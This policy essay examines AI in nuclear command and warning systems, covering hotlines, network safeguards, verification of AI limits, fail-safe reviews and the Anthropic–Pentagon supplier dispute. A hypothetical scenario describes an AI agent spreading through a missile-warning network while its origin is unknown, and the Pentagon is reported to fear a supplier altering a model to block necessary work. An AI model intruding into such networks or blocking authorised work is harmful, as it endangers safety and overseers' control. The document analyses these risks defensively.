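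Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* explains that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that leaders badly needed a quick, direct link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up the following year. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. This promise is close to what Jiang wants, but China isn't a party to the 1971 agreement.

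The existing US–China military hotline has a poor record. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Better equipment wouldn't solve this, but leaders could approve a few messages in advance so that a duty officer could at least reply "received, we are checking" without asking anyone.

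Even a prompt answer may prove little, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call the intrusion an accident. Suppose officers think there is a 50% chance that an intruder is preparing an attack. If the government responsible would deny this 90% of the time when it had no such plans and 80% of the time when it did, a denial would lower the officers' estimate only to 47%.

Now suppose the message includes technical details that help engineers find every copy of the agent. If 60% of governments with no plans to attack would send such details, but only 10% of governments planning an attack would, the estimated chance that the sender is planning an attack falls to about 14%. The hotline should therefore connect engineers as well as generals. The victim's engineers would still have to test anything they received on an isolated copy of the network, because a rival's shutdown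 code could be malicious.

### Safeguards that need no agreement

States have good reason to protect their own networks whatever their rivals promise. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) observes that commanders have an incentive to authenticate orders and limit the damage from one compromised part, because both measures protect their control. But they often resist safeguards that restrict their own orders.

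Specialists disagree about how much AI weakens existing defences. Jiang writes that traditional cybersecurity is completely inadequate against attacks by AI agents. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that autonomous attacks will exploit gaps in defences without making existing controls irrelevant. The IAPS view is more convincing for a well-isolated nuclear network, because an AI agent, like a human attacker, can't use a connection that doesn't exist. But more attackers may now be able to search for gaps. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert operators has helped to limit the effects of most cyber operations, and that AI relieves this shortage.

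The most basic safeguard is to separate the warning and launch networks from each other and from all other networks, so that an intruder in an office computer has no path to a launch order. Separation makes work slower because people have to carry software updates across by hand, and a memory stick used for this can also carry a malicious program. A warning network also can't be fully isolated because it must receive data from distant satellites and radars. The Carnegie Endowment report notes that engineers have modified these systems piecemeal for many years, and that even people with security clearance struggle to map all the connections. Some links between networks may therefore be undocumented.

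Where data have to pass between networks, engineers can install a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. No software fault can make data flow backwards through it. If a warning network sends data out through such a link, an intruder in the receiving network can't use it to reach the warning network. A link that brings sensor data in protects less, because it stops secrets from leaking out but still admits false data. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived. If one message in 100 goes missing at random, sending each message three times reduces the loss to one in a million, but the sender still won't know if someone has cut the fibre.

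Using different suppliers and software makes it harder to corrupt two feeds at once. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any one software package. If both feeds run the same package, the intruder has a 10% chance of getting into both. With two unrelated packages, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of getting into at least one feed rises to 19%. Officers would see more cases in which the feeds disagreed and far fewer in which both showed the same false attack. The state would have to pay for two development teams, and their products might still share a third-party chip or code library.

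Supply-chain checks look for tampering before equipment goes into service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers tampering a particularly serious risk for new command systems, because both the United States and Russia are likely to use widely available commercial technology. Inspectors can take a sample of chips apart, but they may easily miss rare tampering. If five chips in a batch of 1,000 have been tampered with, testing 100 at random has only a 41% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to test about 450 for a 95% chance. If the test destroys the chips, they would lose almost half the batch. Software is easier to check, because a computer can confirm that every copy matches the supplier's original. This check doesn't help if an intruder altered the original, as in the SolarWinds case.

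If the computers fail anyway, crews can switch to manual methods, such as telephoning radar stations and plotting tracks by hand, so an intruder gains less by shutting down the network. But manual work needs extra staff, regular practice and time. In a 30-minute attack, 10 extra minutes on the telephone could use up all the time the president had to decide. The telephones may also depend on the same digital exchange as the network they replace.

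Waiting for independent confirmation is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it can still prevent a mistaken launch after the others have failed. An intruder who makes false missiles appear on a screen can't produce the impacts that would confirm an attack. The equipment costs little, but waiting carries the same risk to silo-based missiles as giving up launch on warning. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts make a similar case for a no-first-use pledge, which they think would simplify NC3 and ease the time pressure.

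The Nuclear Threat Initiative also recommends that the United States and Russia drop any policy of threatening a nuclear response to a cyber attack. If officers can't tell an intrusion from a fault, or one intruder from another, carrying out the threat could start a nuclear war by mistake.

### An AI agent in the warning network

In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, American engineers find an AI agent in the network that carries satellite and radar data to the warning centre. It is copying itself between servers and sending messages out. Parts of its code resemble tools that Chinese hackers have used. Nobody knows whether an official in Beijing ordered the intrusion, the agent strayed from another operation, or a third country sent it.

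| Minutes | Without the safeguards or a working hotline | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Engineers find the agent on servers that process both feeds | They find it only on the satellite side, because the radar feed has separate computers and software |
| 5–15 | They shut the servers down, and the display shows no missiles | They shut down the satellite servers, and the display shows "no data" for that feed |
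| 15–30 | Commanders fear an attack and send bomber crews to their aircraft. Nobody in Beijing answers the telephone | Officers telephone the satellite ground stations. A duty officer in Beijing replies that his government is checking |
| 30–45 | China notices the bombers and raises its own alert level | The United States keeps its alert level unchanged and tells China so. Chinese engineers send details of the agent |
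| 45–60 | A restarted server reports missile launches from China, and officers have no clean feed to check | The same report appears, marked as coming from a compromised feed. By minute 55 the radars should have detected missiles, and they haven't |

In either version, the Americans may still not know after an hour who sent the agent. Without the safeguards, they need to know, because the intruder's purpose is almost their only clue to whether the reported missiles are real. The safeguards let them dismiss the missile reports without knowing who sent the agent, and engineers can deal with it.

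A non-interference pledge would help less during that hour. If China had promised to stay out of NC3, some officers might think an accident more likely, but others might conclude that China had broken its promise because it was about to attack. A rule that only leaders may approve such operations would have been more useful months earlier, when someone was deciding where to send the agent.

The safeguards could still fail. The agent might have reached both feeds through a chip they shared, or Beijing might have taken two days to reply. And if missiles really did leave China at minute 45, officers would distrust the satellite report. The radars might confirm it at about minute 55, some 20 minutes before impact, or much later if the weapons were gliders. A country with all its missiles in silos might feel forced to act before the radars confirmed the attack, using a feed it knew an intruder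 had entered.

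## Could anyone verify or enforce a limit on AI in nuclear command?

In the Taiwan example, the safeguards helped only because the United States had actually installed them. American officers could check this but Chinese officers couldn't, and they would have the same doubt about an American promise to keep AI away from launch decisions. Arms control treaties usually settle such doubts by having inspectors count weapons, but that doesn't work for software.

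### Why nobody can count software

Missile inspections work because missiles are large, slow to build and hard to move unseen. A trained model is a file, so satellites cannot photograph it, engineers can copy it onto any number of drives, and a crew can install or delete it in minutes. In the earlier example of a cap on gliders, a cheating state needed up to 3.7 years to build a dangerous number, whereas a state that had already prepared a forbidden model could switch it on in an afternoon.

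Suppose a state has ten command posts and secretly runs a forbidden model in one of them. Inspectors visit two posts a year, chosen at random. If the state can't hide the model, the inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it in any one year and a 67% chance over five years. If the state has an hour's notice and needs ten minutes to delete the model, their chance of finding it is close to zero.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A state could give its rival the hash of its warning software in January, and in June an inspector could watch a computer in the warning centre calculate it again. A match would mean that the file hadn't changed, and the inspector would learn nothing about how the software works. But the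 inspector would have to trust that computer. A match also wouldn't reveal whether the January version already contained a forbidden model, or whether a second computer was feeding the display. Every routine security update would also change the hash.

Inspectors might look for hardware instead. Large language models usually run on racks of specialised chips that use a lot of power, so a bunker without such racks probably doesn't run a large model itself. But a small classifier can run on an ordinary computer, and a cable can connect the bunker to a large model hundreds of kilometres away.

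Secrecy would be an obstacle even to a perfect inspection method. To prove that a warning centre contains no forbidden model, a state would have to reveal everything else in the room, including the limits of its sensors and the gaps in its coverage, and inspectors would then also know how to blind the centre.

### What partial evidence could show

States could still offer each other weaker kinds of evidence.

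| Evidence | What it would reveal | Secrets it would expose | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine and procedures | Which steps officially need a person | Some of its plans for responding to an attack | Follow a different, secret procedure |
| Descriptions of how leaders authorise orders | Who must approve a launch | Who takes command if the leader dies | Describe the peacetime system and switch to another in a war |
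| Exchanges on test methods | How strictly it tests its software | Sensor limits, if the tests use real data | Present tests that it never runs |
| Observed exercises | How a crew handles a wrong assessment | Timings, staffing and the layout of the room | Rehearse the crew and switch off the AI |
| Joint trials on dummy systems | Whether a limit is workable and both sides understand it the same way | Very little | It wouldn't need to, since the trial doesn't involve the real system |
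| Whistle-blower protection | Violations that insiders know about | Anything else an insider gives away | Punish informers quietly, or send a false one |

A state could easily publish a false procedure, but maintaining the deception would be harder. Its crews would have to train on the real procedure, so hundreds of people might know that the published version was untrue. Publishing a description of how leaders authorise orders is riskier for an honest state, because an attacker could use it to work out whom to kill first.

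Observers at an exercise would learn the most if they could choose when to feed the crew a false alarm. They could see whether the officers telephoned a radar station or simply approved what was on the screen. A good performance would show that this crew could work without AI, but not that it does so when nobody is watching.

In a joint trial, engineers from two countries would build a mock warning centre with invented satellites and radars. They could test a rule such as the earlier sample clause, which requires a separate report from every sensor, and check whether they mean the same thing by "assessment". The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, and a mock system would give engineers in those talks something to test. A joint trial is probably the best place to start, although it would not verify that either country was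 keeping to a limit.

Whistle-blowing is the only item in the table that could directly reveal a hidden system. Suppose 50 people know about a violation, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then 39% a year. If legal protection doubled each person's chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would rise to 64%. If only five people knew, it would be about 5% without protection and 10% with it. Protection would work unevenly, since an American officer could go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Russian or Chinese officer would have no comparable outlet. American negotiators could fairly object that their violations were more likely to be exposed.

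Several weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has broken the limit. Suppose also that an honest rival would always pass an observed exercise, and a cheating one would pass 80% of the time. One pass would lower the estimate only to about 26%. Passes on four independent checks of the same quality would lower it to about 15%. But if one well-rehearsed deception could defeat all four checks, the estimate would stay at about 26%.

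A state can show that it has a safeguard more easily than it can show that it doesn't have a piece of software. It could let visitors see a screen with a separate radar report, or watch a crew practise without the AI, but it can't show them that none of its computers contains a model. Negotiators who want any evidence of compliance should therefore prefer rules that require safeguards over rules that ban software.

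### Would states keep the limit anyway?

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons may not need inspectors, because states may have no reason to break it. A machine that launches by mistake would probably bring nuclear retaliation on its own country, and a leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up personal control of the state's most powerful weapons. On this argument, each state gains from keeping machines away from launch whether or not its rivals do the same.

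The argument is sound for a state that trusts its forces to survive an attack, but it can fail for one that fears decapitation, a strike that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. Suppose an automated launch system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch but deters half of all decapitation attacks, and that the two disasters are equally bad. If a secure state puts the yearly chance of a decapitation attack at 1 in 100,000, automation removes a risk of 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of the risk it adds. If a frightened state puts that chance at 1 in 1,000, automation removes a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the risk it adds.

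The frightened state could easily be wrong. If the machine's real error rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, the system would do twice as much harm as good, even on that state's own estimate of the threat. But nobody can measure such an error rate in advance, and a leader worried about American missiles may give it little thought. Perimeter suggests that Soviet leaders saw their choice in roughly these terms.

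If a state automates its nuclear retaliation because it fears American missiles, inspecting American AI software wouldn't help it. Other countries might still learn of that state's own violation without inspections, because automated retaliation deters only enemies who know about it, which gives the state a reason to reveal it.

Self-interest gives governments much less reason to limit AI in warning and advice. They expect to gain from using it, and no single mistake in a summary looks like giving up control.

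### Reviewing one's own system

A state has access to all its own secrets, so it can examine itself far more thoroughly than any rival could. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered such a review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The act became law 11 months before ChatGPT's release, so its drafters could hardly have had today's language models in mind.

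In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. She thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She also wants governments to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, as well as the command system itself.

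That wider scope matters because a reviewer who examined only the launch network would never have found the chatbot involved in the false report about the Chinese ship. A useful review would probably begin by listing every trained model whose output can reach a nuclear decision, including models in commercial software bought for other purposes. The reviewers would then feed false outputs into the process during exercises and record where people caught them. Few people are qualified to do this because, as Williams points out, the builders of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

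Reviews also go out of date. If a state reviewed its system every five years and updated the software every month, it would install about 60 updates between reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' rule that any new use needs fresh authorisation would partly address this problem.

A rival would learn little from a secret review, and a government could choose friendly reviewers or ignore their findings. The government could at least announce that a review had taken place, who led it and how many recommendations had been carried out. Such an announcement would be easy to fake, but a review is useful mainly because it helps the government find faults in its own systems.

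### Laws, contracts and suppliers

Domestic law can cover systems that foreign inspectors can't examine. Congress's existing statement that AI "should not" compromise human action in carrying out the president's decisions contains little that anyone could enforce. A ban on spending, like the one in the 2023 bill, would be stronger because every system needs funding, which auditors can trace. Getto wants Congress to go further and keep AI out of the nuclear command architecture entirely, building on a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin on military AI. Such a law would face the same problem of definition as other broad bans. Congress would also have to rely on its own cleared staff to find violations, since the public would almost never hear of one.

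Procurement rules apply before the government pays. A contract could require the supplier to disclose every trained model in a product, keep records of each model's outputs and ask permission before updating it. These terms might reveal a language model hidden in ordinary office software, but not a model that government engineers built themselves or an AI-written report from another agency.

Suppliers can also set limits through their own terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this, and the dispute went to court. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons in its contract and through safeguards built into the models. Fortune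 (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to remove both limits and use the models "for any lawful purpose".

The Pentagon held that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, traced the dispute with Anthropic to a debate over Golden Dome. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he says the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. On this view, the government already has its own safeguards, and a supplier's restrictions might hinder the military during an attack.

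Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and can't match the judgement of trained troops. The company said it wanted only narrow assurances. It rejected the Pentagon's proposed compromise because it thought the wording would let the safeguards be "disregarded at will", another Fortune (2026) article reports.

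An exchange about a hypothetical missile attack made the quarrel worse. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration's view say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack, while people familiar with Anthropic's view say the company made an offer on missile defence. In a defence official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting takes place about a month later. Nobody has published a transcript, so it is hard to know what Amodei said.

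On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which applied different laws and reached different results. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

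In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to block work it considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

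Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic also says the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

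The dispute concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, and neither of Anthropic's two limits would obviously stop an officer from using Claude to summarise missile warnings. Suppliers' terms look like a weak way to control AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon can turn to another company, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage others from insisting on limits. The Pentagon is also right that a warning system can't depend on a phone call to a supplier while missiles are in the air. But that is a reason to settle the limits beforehand, and it doesn't answer Amodei's point about reliability. Getto would leave the limits to the law rather than to the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. That seems right for nuclear command, because a law would bind every supplier and still apply after a contract ended.

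### Where the talks stand

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have their own long-running forum. In January 2022 their leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said that each intended to keep strengthening its national measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. The text, published in Russian in TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, doesn't mention AI, but fail-safe reviews would be an obvious way to act on that intention. In September 2026 Kimball still saw no sustained discussion of human control among the nuclear-weapon states.

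They also disagree about who should take part in talks. ECFR notes that Russia has wanted Britain and France in any multilateral arms control talks, while those two have been reluctant to join talks outside the five-power forum. China's main proposal to the five is a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States and China held separate arms control consultations with each other in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

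The two countries have made more progress on AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the dialogue will include sharing test methods and a direct channel for serious AI incidents. It is unclear whether the first session took place on time.

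The topics Bessent has named include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Nuclear command isn't among them, but engineers who had learned to compare tests of commercial models could later try the same methods on a dummy warning system.

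Before the incident channel can be useful, each government must also require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Melanie Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

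At their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi apparently went a little further. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but a person can be "involved" without controlling anything. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

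Putin joined them on 19 November for a three-way summit. Their declaration, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. The three leaders repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no date for the dialogue, and the declaration doesn't mention AI.

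The declaration commits the three governments to very little. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact at working level. The phrase "reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI in warning centres if one of the governments raises it.
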